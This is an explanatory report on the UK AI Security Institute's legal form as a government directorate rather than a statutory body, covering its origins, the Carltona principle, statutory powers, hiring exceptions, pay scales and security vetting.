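# Why the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and not a statutory body

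## What the institute is, and what kinds of public body Britain has

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests advanced AI models and studies the dangers they could pose. Its researchers examine models from the leading developers before and after release. They try to find out, for example, how much a model helps someone planning a cyber attack, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, and whether people could keep control of a system that did not behave as its makers intended. They also release some of their testing software publicly, fund outside research and advise ministers and allied governments. The institute's parent department until July 2026 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which reported in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In mid-2026 the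 institute said it had over 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers.

Ministers set the institute up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its current name in February 2025. On its website the AI Security Institute calls itself a directorate of DSIT, meaning a division of the department staffed by civil servants and led by a director. That description is out of date, because a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reorganisation, assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and co-ordinates the other departments. Two days later a government press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed it more exactly, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the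 Cabinet. The Cabinet Office has since announced a change in the institute's leadership, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, still had a footer placing the institute in DSIT.

No Act of Parliament created AISI, and neither July announcement mentions one. The same is true of most teams in any British ministry, but Parliament passed laws to set up most of the bodies people tend to compare AISI with, such as regulators and research councils. To judge how much this difference matters, one needs to know what an Act would change, and therefore what other forms a public body can take.

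### The forms, from nearest to ministers to furthest

The Cabinet Office's 2016 guidance, *Classification Of Public Bodies*, tells officials to choose a form according to how much freedom from ministers the work requires. It recognises three kinds of arm's-length body: executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments. Ministers fund and answer for these bodies but do not run them from day to day. A directorate is closer to ministers than any of the three, while a statutory corporation, a legal person created by an Act, is usually the furthest from them.

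| Form | Who employs the staff | Who makes its contracts | Who answers to Parliament | Who can close it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | The department (civil servants) | The minister, acting through officials | The minister; the permanent secretary for money | The minister or prime minister | Building Digital UK, from November 2025 |
| Executive agency | The department (civil servants) | The minister, usually through the agency's officials | The minister; the chief executive also answers for money | Ministers, by administrative decision | Met Office |
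| Non-departmental public body | Usually the body itself (public servants) | Usually the body itself | The minister; the chief executive also answers for money | Parliament if an Act created it; otherwise usually ministers | UK Research and Innovation |
| Non-ministerial department | The Crown (civil servants) | The department, for the Crown | Usually a sponsoring minister; its own accounting officer for money | Parliament if an Act created it; otherwise the prime minister | Food Standards Agency |
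| Statutory corporation | The corporation | The corporation | Its own leaders before committees; a minister for policy and appointments | Parliament, or a minister if an Act allows it | Ofcom |

A directorate has no legal existence of its own, so it cannot own a computer, employ a researcher or be sued. Legally, the department does everything that is done in the directorate's name. The nearest match in the Cabinet Office guidance is the "office or taskforce", which a minister can set up at will, without legislation, and which works within the department's ordinary rules. Under the guidance, such a unit should be small and usually last less than three years, but AISI reached three years in November 2026.

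DSIT (2026), in a statement of who answered for its spending, described spending authority passing from the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, to directors general and then to directors. The permanent secretary was also the principal accounting officer, and so answered personally to Parliament for the whole budget. The statement lists each of the department's agencies and other bodies, but not AISI, because it was inside the core department.

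Ministers answer for AISI in Parliament. In July 2025 an MP asked how its remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the junior minister Feryal Clark replied for the government. Her answer, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces, also shows that the two institutes differ in status. The technology secretary wanted the Turing to shift towards defence and national security but could only propose it, because the Turing was an independent organisation and was handling the change internally. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so a minister can decide to change its remit.

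An executive agency is legally part of its department, though it has its own name, chief executive and accounts, and outsiders often take it for a separate organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Executive Agencies*, a guide for officials, explains that departments create agencies by administrative action and that the staff remain the department's civil servants. Creating an agency makes responsibility clearer, because the permanent secretary makes the chief executive accounting officer for the agency's money. Under the UK government's *Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*, a department must get agreement from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, before it can create an agency.

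Ministers can end an agency about as easily as a directorate, even though an agency has its own chief executive and logo. DSIT ended two agencies in its last year. On 13 October 2025 the government announced that Building Digital UK, the agency for broadband and mobile coverage, would become part of the department, and the change took effect nineteen days later, on 1 November. The UK Space Agency lost its agency status on 31 March 2026, after about seven months' notice.

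A non-departmental public body normally has its own legal personality, separate from its department's, so it signs its own contracts and hires its own staff, who are public servants but not civil servants. A board stands between the body and the minister. The department pays it a grant and sets the broad strategy, and the body decides how to spend the money within that strategy. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, is a large example. UKRI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) cites on its opening page the part of the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 under which the report is presented to Parliament.

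Not every such body has its own Act, though. DSIT's list of non-departmental public bodies also included UK Shared Business Services Limited, which is a company. According to Cabinet Office guidance, a body can be both a company and an arm's-length body. So in 2023 ministers had an alternative to both a directorate and a body with its own Act. They could in principle have put AISI in a company with its own board and payroll, without passing a new law.

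Non-ministerial departments fit the scale less neatly. Their staff are civil servants, as in a directorate, but no minister runs them. The Food Standards Agency is one, despite its name. Parliament created it by an Act of 1999 so that advice on food would not come from the ministry that also represented farmers' interests. Such a department usually has its own "estimate", a budget that Parliament votes to it directly, and it reports to Parliament through a sponsoring minister in another department. The Cabinet Office says the form is rarely the best choice for a new body, partly because accountability to Parliament can be weaker.

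"Statutory corporation" is strictly a legal form, which the Cabinet Office calls a means of incorporation, so a statutory corporation can also belong to one of the categories of public body. UK Research and Innovation, for example, is also a non-departmental public body. Ofcom, the communications regulator, shows the form at its most independent. An Act of 2002 created it, and DSIT classed it as central government but outside the usual arm's-length categories. The secretary of state appoints its chair and non-executive directors but cannot abolish it without going back to Parliament.

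An Act gives a public body only limited protection from closure, as the history of the Office of Tax Simplification shows. The office began in 2010 as a small unit inside the Treasury, set up to suggest ways to simplify taxes, and the Cabinet Office guidance still lists it as an example of an office within a department. The Finance Act 2016 gave it statutory status. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced that he was closing it, and it survived until the following July, when another Finance Act abolished it. Its statutory status delayed its closure by some months and obliged the government to legislate, which a government with a majority could do without much trouble.

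### How a unit can exist without an Act

Two old principles of public law allow AISI to work without a statute behind it. The first, the Carltona principle, is that an official's decision is in law the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. In 1942 the Ministry of Works used emergency regulations to take over a factory belonging to a food company, Carltona Ltd. An assistant secretary, a mid-ranking civil servant, had made the decision and signed the notice. The company argued in court that the people to whom the law gave the power had never considered the matter themselves. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943. Lord Greene, the presiding judge, reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each in person, so Parliament must expect officials to do the work.

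Under this Carltona principle, a minister does not have to delegate powers formally to an official, because the law treats the two as one. A directorate therefore needs no legal existence of its own. If an official at AISI agrees to rent computing time, the minister's department has agreed to it. Officials likewise make agreements with developers, such as the institute's research memorandum with Google DeepMind, on the department's behalf. The courts start from the presumption that officials may act for the minister, but there are exceptions. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a 1973 detention order against the Irish republican Gerry Adams was invalid because a junior minister had made it, when the wording of the law required the secretary of state to consider it personally.

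The principle covers people inside the department. The staff of a separate legal person, such as UK Research and Innovation, do not count as the minister for this purpose, so they need another source of authority, such as an Act, a royal charter or a company's articles. Moving AISI to arm's length would therefore mean writing down what it may do, which nobody has to do for a directorate.

Carltona determines whose act it is, but the minister must also have the power to do it. Much of what ministers do is not authorised by any statute. The common law, which judges have built up case by case, lets them make contracts, hire people, commission research, publish reports and hold talks with companies, much as a private person may do anything that no law forbids. In 1945 Sir Granville Ram, then the government's senior legislative drafter, stated this power broadly in a memorandum, writing that a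 minister may do whatever the Crown may do unless a statute rules it out. Officials relied on this "Ram doctrine" for decades.

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend. In 2008 Congleton council and Shrewsbury and Atcham council challenged ministers who had begun planning a reorganisation of local government before Parliament had passed the necessary Act. The Court of Appeal let the plans stand, but its judges differed on how freely ministers may act without a statute, and one thought the comparison with a private person was misleading. Five years later the House of Lords Constitution Committee advised the government to stop using Ram's name for these powers because the phrase described them inaccurately. It is settled that ministers must act reasonably and for a public purpose, that Parliament must vote the money, and that ministers must follow any statute that already governs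 the subject.

None of this makes AISI's daily work difficult. A minister can recruit machine-learning researchers, write tests and ask a developer for early access to a model, just as a university or a private company could. AISI's position is weaker when it wants to compel a company to hand something over, because a minister must point to a law that allows it. This rule, which still holds, was applied in *Entick v Carrington* (1765), after the king's messengers had broken into a writer's house and taken his papers on a secretary of state's warrant. The court found that no law gave the minister such a power.

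### Status is one thing and powers are another

People who call for AISI to go "on a statutory footing" may want it to have either statutory status or statutory powers. A body has statutory status if an Act of Parliament establishes it, so that only Parliament, or someone using a power Parliament has granted, can abolish it. Statutory powers are legal powers over others, such as a power to demand access to an AI model. A public body can have either without the other.

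| | Has statutory powers over others | Has no such powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Has statutory status** | Ofcom | UK Research and Innovation |
| **Has no statutory status** | Investment Security Unit | AISI |

Ofcom has both statutory status and regulatory powers. Parliament created it and has since given it power to demand information from internet companies and to fine them. UK Research and Innovation has statutory status but no regulatory powers. It can attach conditions to a grant, but it cannot give orders to a laboratory it does not fund. ARIA, the research funder that Parliament created in 2022, is in the same position.

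The Investment Security Unit is a useful comparison for AISI because its officials exercise legal powers even though no Act created the unit. They examine takeovers that might threaten national security. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers power to demand information about a deal and to block or unwind it, and the unit's officials carry out that work in the minister's name. Executive agencies can work the same way, and the Cabinet Office says they may carry out statutory and regulatory functions on behalf of ministers. Because the powers belong to a particular minister, moving them can take some legal work. When the unit joined the Cabinet Office in 2023, the government made an order to transfer the Act's functions to a different minister. In July 2026 the government moved the unit to the new business and science department, in the same reorganisation that moved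 AISI there.

AISI has no statutory status or powers. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the DSIT paper that announced it to Parliament, ministers wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It would not certify any system as safe, and it would set up voluntary channels for sharing information. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

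Parliament could give a minister the power to demand a model for testing without legislating about AISI itself. The institute's officials could use that power under the Carltona principle while remaining an ordinary part of a department. An Act could also make AISI as permanent as UK Research and Innovation without giving it any new right to see a model. Such an Act would help protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it or narrow its work, but it would do little about a developer who refused access.

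Statutory powers and statutory status are easy to confuse in parliamentary exchanges. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Clark's reply that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Clark made no commitment on powers and did not mention status. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". Those would be duties on the companies, and somebody would need the power to enforce them, but Parliament could give that job to Ofcom, to a new regulator or to the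 minister whose officials staff AISI.

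## Why ministers built it inside a department

AISI grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up for a rather different purpose. In March 2023 the government announced a team to work on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and in April it gave the team its first funding. In the 24 April press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said this Foundation Model Taskforce would build "sovereign" AI capability, invest in AI for public services and start pilots within six months. Safety was also part of the plan, largely because ministers thought people would not adopt systems they did not trust.

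Ministers modelled the team's structure on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit inside the business department that bought Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020. Its chair came from outside government and reported to the prime minister. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the new taskforce's unpaid chair, reporting directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said the team would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce so that it could take decisions quickly.

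By then the taskforce's purpose was changing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had met Sunak in May and discussed the risk that AI could threaten human existence. Hogarth had publicly warned against rushing to build AI with human-level abilities, and his appointment moved the taskforce from growth towards safety. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement, explained that the new name acknowledged the team's work on the risks of the most advanced models.

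In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government, but added in a note at the end that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. DSIT's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the Treasury controlled its spending like the rest of the department's. Hogarth could go straight to the prime minister, and the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had come from the prime minister's private office, but the department funded the taskforce and employed its staff.

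Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and it opened on 2 November, the last day of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Institute*, a later progress report (Hogarth, 2024), credited the decision to Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who wanted to give the taskforce a longer life and a larger mission. DSIT set out the plan in a command paper (a document that ministers formally present to Parliament). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* divided the taskforce's work. The institute took over the safety research and model testing, along with the research team, the chair and the advisory board. Finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capability stayed in DSIT as policy functions, so the institute never took on most of what ministers had promised in April.

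The government's wording could give the impression that the institute was leaving the department. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), a report for the civil service press, repeated the government's statement that some functions would "remain in" DSIT while the taskforce became an institute. Ministers had called it a new institution for the long term, and the command paper's section on establishing it did not specify a legal form. Donelan settled the matter six weeks later, when an MP asked whether the institute would help with the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation. She replied that the institute was part of the department and would support the work as other civil servants would.

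### The reasons ministers gave

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered in October, Sunak (2023) noted that the companies building advanced AI were the only ones testing it, and argued that the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. The command paper made the point less sharply. It said that a few private organisations evaluated the most advanced models, mostly inside the companies themselves, and that governments could not check the results. Ministers wanted testers who were free of commercial pressure, and a university or an arm's-length body could have met that need as well as a directorate.

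National security ruled out some of those alternatives. DSIT argued that only governments could run national security tests, because the testers would need very sensitive knowledge. For instance, to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which details matter, and governments keep some of those details secret. The taskforce had already put the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser on its advisory board. The need for secret knowledge is a good reason to keep the work within the state, but it does not require a directorate inside a department. AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, is a government-owned company and a non-departmental public body.

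Ministers also said that the tests should be publicly accountable, and Sunak spoke of the "power and legitimacy" that only nation states have. A directorate gives Parliament a simple line of responsibility through the minister, but this does not guarantee that MPs learn much. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records the evidence that Donelan and her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, gave to MPs in December 2023. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, asked how DSIT handled conflicts of interest among the institute's leaders. Munby said that she had gone through Hogarth's investments with him line by line and that he had agreed to sell everything related to the taskforce's work. She did not offer to publish a declaration, though she said more details might follow once the sales were complete. Long Bailey remarked that MPs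 would just have to take the department's word for it, and Munby replied that this was how the process usually worked in government. A public body with its own board would normally publish a register of the board members' interests.

At the same hearing, Donelan's main argument was urgency. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether the government would bring in an AI Bill during that session of Parliament, and she said no. She told him that the next set of models would arrive within six months, while an Act takes about a year on average, and that a new regulator would also take a long time to set up. She said the European Union's AI Office would not be fully working for two or three years, whereas the institute could test models straight away because it had existed as a taskforce for months.

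She also argued that ministers needed to understand the technology before they legislated. Sunak had said much the same in October, when he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. On this view, the institute's job was to supply the evidence for later rules, which helps explain why ministers insisted it was not a regulator. Donelan accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

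Clark, unconvinced, asked how a one-clause Bill giving existing regulators a legal duty to take account of the government's AI principles could stifle innovation. The government had said in a policy paper in March that it expected to introduce such a duty. Donelan answered that it would be very peculiar to legislate on that point alone. Outside the committee, as Ritchie and colleagues note, Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, was calling for binding requirements on the companies. Neither the duty on regulators nor the requirements on companies would have changed the institute's status.

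Urgency explains well why ministers started testing without waiting for an Act. It explains less well why they left the institute without one afterwards, because a unit can start inside a department and be given a statutory basis later, as the Office of Tax Simplification was.

### The reasons one has to infer

All these reasons concern why the state should test AI models, or why it should not yet regulate them. In the speech, the command paper and the December evidence, ministers did not compare a directorate with an executive agency or a non-departmental public body, so their reasons for choosing a directorate can only be inferred from the circumstances. Some of these inferences are more certain than others.

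The safest explanation is that the institute stayed in DSIT because the taskforce was already there. The taskforce had researchers, civil servants, a budget and an accounting officer, and it kept all of these when its name changed. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described the change as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing", but its legal status stayed the same. The institute's first task was to be ready for models due the following year, and transferring staff and contracts to a new employer would have interfered with that.

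The lack of a Bill almost certainly ruled out a body with its own Act, at least for that session. It did not rule out an executive agency or a government-owned company, because neither needs an Act.

Ministers may also have wanted to keep the institute easy to redirect. When an MP asked whether its remit would grow, Donelan said the government would constantly have to evaluate what the institute should do. Changing the remit is simpler for a directorate than for an arm's-length body, whose framework document would need rewriting. But Donelan was talking about how fast the technology moved, and nothing she said shows that she had compared a directorate with the alternatives.

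Finally, the government's own rules discouraged new public bodies, and a directorate did not have to satisfy them.

### The tests for a separate body

The rules in force in 2023 came from guidance that the UK government had issued in 2018. Under it, departments should set up a new arm's-length body only as a last resort, when there is no viable alternative, and only if the work meets at least one of three tests:

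1. It is a technical function that needs external expertise.
2. It has to be done, and be seen to be done, with "absolute political impartiality".
3. It has to be done independently of ministers in order to establish facts or figures with integrity.

*When should public bodies exist?* (Gill and Dalton, 2023), a paper for the Institute for Government think tank, traces the tests to a speech David Cameron gave in 2009, before he became prime minister, and to his party's plans to cut the number of public bodies. A parliamentary committee doubted at the time that anyone had thought the tests through, and governments have applied them unevenly since. The Institute for Government still gives the same three tests in its guide to public bodies.

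Before a department can create a new body, its policy team must consider alternatives, such as doing the work in-house or setting up a temporary body for less than three years. The department's specialists on public bodies review the proposal, and then the Cabinet Office does. The department also writes a full business case with costs and a comparison of options. Ministers in the Cabinet Office and the Treasury must approve the body before anyone announces it, even in shadow form, and the department must then publish the business case. The 2018 guidance also required new bodies to be at least 60 miles from central London unless they could prove an unequivocal need to be there. AISI, which has its headquarters in London, would have had to prove that need.

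None of this applied to a directorate. The process would probably not have stopped Sunak, who could have pressed his ministers to approve the plan quickly. But DSIT would have had to explain in public why it could not do the work itself when it was already doing it.

AISI would have passed the technical test easily. According to the taskforce's first report, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, and one of them was a researcher with experience of frontier AI. Donelan told the committee that people said everyone who truly understood the field would fit into one train carriage. But the test is only whether the work needs outside experts, and by November the taskforce had shown that a department could recruit some. Gill and Dalton point out that non-departmental public bodies can have their own pay structures, and that many could not attract staff on civil service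 pay, so a separate body might have recruited experts more easily.

The case based on political impartiality was weaker. The institute's job was partly to advise ministers, and Donelan expected it to contribute to the government's policy on regulation, which is ordinary civil service work. Civil servants already have a duty to be impartial between parties, and few people in 2023 saw AI testing as a party matter. The best argument on the other side was that the institute would provide the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and other countries might trust that work more if it did not come from a British ministry. But this was a small part of the institute's job, and "absolute" impartiality is a demanding standard.

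The test about establishing facts gave the strongest case for separation. Whether a model can help with a cyber attack, or whether its safeguards hold, is a question of fact, and people outside government would have to rely on the answer. DSIT said the institute could become a trusted intermediary between companies and governments. The Treasury's rulebook on public money, which the 2018 guidance quotes, lists "demonstrating the integrity of independent assessment" among the good reasons for a new body. DSIT also had a conflict of interest, because it was responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain, and Sunak presented safety as a way to bring in more jobs and investment. A minister might not welcome a damaging finding about a company that was about to invest. Parliament had created the Food Standards Agency to deal with a similar conflict over food.

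But much of the institute's early work was for the government's own use. Ministers who want to know how dangerous a model is have good reason to want an accurate answer, and the institute does not need to be independent of them to provide one. Not every kind of arm's-length body would have made it more independent, either. Gill and Dalton advise against executive agencies where work has to be independent of ministers, because departments manage some of them very closely. The realistic alternative was a non-departmental public body, set up with or without an Act of Parliament.

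So AISI met at least one of the tests, probably two, and one was enough. But in 2023 it could not easily meet the last-resort rule, because a viable alternative existed and was already testing models. Gill and Dalton describe a similar case from the same summer. The Office for Local Government, which scrutinised councils, was a unit inside the department for local government, although they thought its work met at least two of the tests. They wanted the government to drop the last-resort rule and ask instead whether a separate body would do the work better, whether the work needed more independence than a department could give, and whether the benefits justified the cost. AISI would have had a better chance under those questions, but it might still have failed on cost, because it had only 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and a board, payroll and accounts are a lot of overhead for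 a team that small.

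## Hiring staff and starting work quickly

The researchers AISI employs directly are civil servants because the institute is part of a department. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, sets detailed rules for this and audits whether departments follow them. The rules do not cover the staff of a typical non-departmental public body or government-owned company, so a directorate has less freedom in hiring than bodies further from ministers.

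### How a department fills a post

To create a new post, a manager first has to get approval and find the money in the team's budget. The department then gives the post a grade, which determines the salary range. Most civil servants are in grades from administrative assistant to Grade 6. Above them is the senior civil service, where deputy directors are in pay band 1, directors in pay band 2 and directors general in pay band 3.

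Next the department advertises the job, normally on the Civil Service Jobs website, and lists the selection criteria. A panel scores the applications, interviews the best candidates and offers the job to whoever comes top. Before starting, the recruit must pass identity and criminal record checks and, for some jobs, national security vetting.

AISI still fills many jobs this way. In mid-2026 it advertised for an official to work on pay policy, and the process was a sift of CVs and statements, a short preliminary conversation, a structured interview with an exercise, and a panel of senior officials. Shortlisted candidates for director, a post advertised in June 2026, also had to do a take-home task and meet staff before the final interview.

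AI researchers are used to faster hiring. Employers in the field normally take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

### Hiring without open competition

The 2010 Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments from other employers and highly specialist skills. In most cases a department can make a temporary appointment by exception on its own authority, and the Commission audits it later. But the Commission must approve the appointment in advance if the job is at pay band 2 or above, or if the salary reaches the bottom of that band.

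This second condition affected AISI badly. Pay band 2 is for directors, and the salary for AISI's director started at £100,000 in 2026. Many of its engineers earn more than that although they aren't directors, so DSIT would have needed the regulator's permission for each of them.

In 2024 AISI raised the problem with the Civil Service Commission. DSIT's business case argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let a department get approval for several appointments by exception before it knows who the people will be, as long as each appointment meets conditions agreed beforehand. For AISI the conditions covered the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute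 reported regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission later expanded the pilot, raised DSIT's allowance of exceptions and offered the arrangement to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission has not given a total for the people hired this way, but its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments that departments reported between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 entries, from across government, were all secondments, so AISI was the only programme on the list using class approvals to hire its own temporary staff.

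Fifteen is a minimum for those months, because the list omits people whose names the Commission withheld and anyone paid below the pay band 2 threshold. The Commission's account of the pilot is a success story on its own website, and it gives no hiring times from before and after. It is good evidence that AISI filled some senior technical jobs without the usual competition, but it doesn't show how many weeks this saved. AISI's own selection process also takes time. Its *Careers* page tells technical applicants to expect one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews.

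### What AISI pays

AISI pays technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical allowance", which is ordinary taxable pay. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 notice for researchers, lists five levels.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
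| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Policy and operations staff do not get this allowance. The pay policy job, a senior executive officer post, offered £44,620, and an AISI strategy post offered £54,415. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an AISI advert from spring 2026, offered £81,000 to £117,800 for running the institute's hiring, finance and security. A Level 7 researcher therefore earns at least £27,000 more than this deputy director, and could earn more than the director, whose range was £100,000 to £162,500.

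AI companies pay far more than AISI. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000 a year, and the lowest of those salaries was well above AISI's maximum. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless say that one of the institute's main achievements is attracting technical talent to government for less than the private sector pays.

The Cabinet Office issues guidance each year limiting what departments may pay, and a department that wants to exceed it has to make a business case. AISI's technical jobs are outside the standard pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI. When the institute opened, Treasury rules also required ministerial approval for salaries of £150,000 or more. AISI's maximum of £145,000 may have been set to stay below that threshold.

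The allowance has not settled the question of pay. In an earlier round of adverts, AISI offered the same totals with lower base salaries, for example £68,770 plus an allowance of £76,230 at Level 7. When base salaries rose, the allowance shrank by the same amount, so the offer to a new recruit at that level stayed at £145,000. The recruit gained only a slightly larger pension, because the employer's contribution of 28.97% applies to the base salary alone. By mid-2026 AISI described pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. It wanted to hire an official to gather evidence for individual senior pay cases and help put proposals to DSIT and the rest of government. A company competing for the same researchers could agree pay much faster.

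### From announcement to first tests

The work began well before the class approvals. The table starts with the first funding announcement and rounds intervals to the nearest half-month.

| Date | Event | Months since previous event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers announce £100 million for the taskforce | – | – |
| 18 June 2023 | Government appoints Ian Hogarth as chair | 2 | 2 |
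| 7 September 2023 | Taskforce publishes its first progress report and names its first research recruits | 2½ | 4½ |
| 2 November 2023 | AISI opens | 2 | 6½ |
| 20 May 2024 | AISI publishes its first evaluation results | 6½ | 13 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic confirms that AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | 1 | 14 |

The last date is the least certain, because AISI may well have tested unreleased models earlier. Neither it nor the developers announced every test, but Anthropic's statement was one of the first to name a model. The results published in May 2024 covered five models that were already publicly available.

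The institute was set up quickly by government standards. Assembling a research team and opening the institute took about six months, whereas ARIA, which needed an Act, took almost two years to go from announcement to legal existence. Publishing the first test results took about another six months. The institute could already employ staff and had a budget during that time, so its legal form can explain little of the second six months. The researchers had to design tests for which there was no accepted method, and developers had to agree to take part.

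### How much of the speed came from the legal form

Being in a department helped the taskforce start quickly in 2023. DSIT was only two months old when ministers announced the taskforce, but it had taken over staff and offices from older departments. It could hire researchers, buy computing time and provide desks without first creating a new legal body. It could also borrow civil servants from other departments, and those who already had security clearance could start sensitive work sooner than newcomers. The taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's office in this way.

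The research team kept the same employer when the taskforce became the institute, so nobody had to transfer its contracts. DSIT said at the time that companies and charities had also offered to lend staff.

Legal form cannot fully explain how quickly AISI hired staff and started work, though, because every other Whitehall directorate has the same one. Few have a chair who reports to the prime minister, a special pay scale or permission to appoint senior engineers without open competition. AISI obtained these because ministers treated its work as urgent. The Commission grants class approvals only where a department shows a "clear and compelling business need", and DSIT argued for one partly by citing the government's strategic goal. A unit with equally scarce skills but no interest from Downing Street would have found it harder to make that case.

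The class approvals do not explain the launch either, because AISI asked for them in 2024, after it had opened. In January 2024, a notice on WiredGov, a public-sector news service, still directed applicants for research scientist and research engineer posts to Civil Service Jobs, the ordinary recruitment website. The approvals helped the institute grow, but the obstacle they removed existed only because its staff were civil servants. A government-owned company would not have needed the Commission's permission, though it would still have faced Treasury limits on senior pay.

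The evidence suggests that the department saved the taskforce the months it would have spent setting itself up as an employer, and that the prime minister's backing then persuaded other parts of government to relax their rules. A company set up inside DSIT's offices with the same backing might have caught up within a year or so, but it would probably not have been ready by November 2023, the date ministers cared about.

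### Vetting and two-year contracts

Security vetting limits AISI's choice of staff more than the rules on competition do. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But the two middle levels of vetting, the counter-terrorist check and security check clearance, usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest, developed vetting, usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from California may therefore be able to join AISI but not see all the material that colleagues can. In an advert for work on chemical and biological risks, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, AISI asked for people who could pass developed vetting and warned that this largely meant UK nationals.

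Vetting can restrict management jobs too. For the deputy director's post in spring 2026, a parental leave cover, AISI would consider only people who already had active security check clearance. That excluded most people working in technology companies, although the advert said the job needed someone as comfortable with research engineers as with Treasury processes. But these delays come from the secrecy of the work, and an arm's-length body handling the same material would have had them too.

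The two-year limit is a drawback of the exceptions. The first of the 15 people on the Commission's list will finish their terms in about spring 2027. AISI can ask the Commission to extend a senior appointment, or the person can apply for a permanent job through open competition. One of the ten exceptions also allows a department to make some temporary staff permanent. Each of these routes takes time and approval, and a researcher who is unsure of the outcome has a good reason to consider other job offers.

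### How many people work there, and how many leave

AISI has grown quickly from the one frontier AI researcher DSIT had in June 2023. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026. Its total size is less clear. The job advert for a deputy director in spring 2026 gave around 250 staff, while the one for the director in June gave approximately 200. The institute may have shrunk, or one figure may include secondees and contractors that the other excludes.

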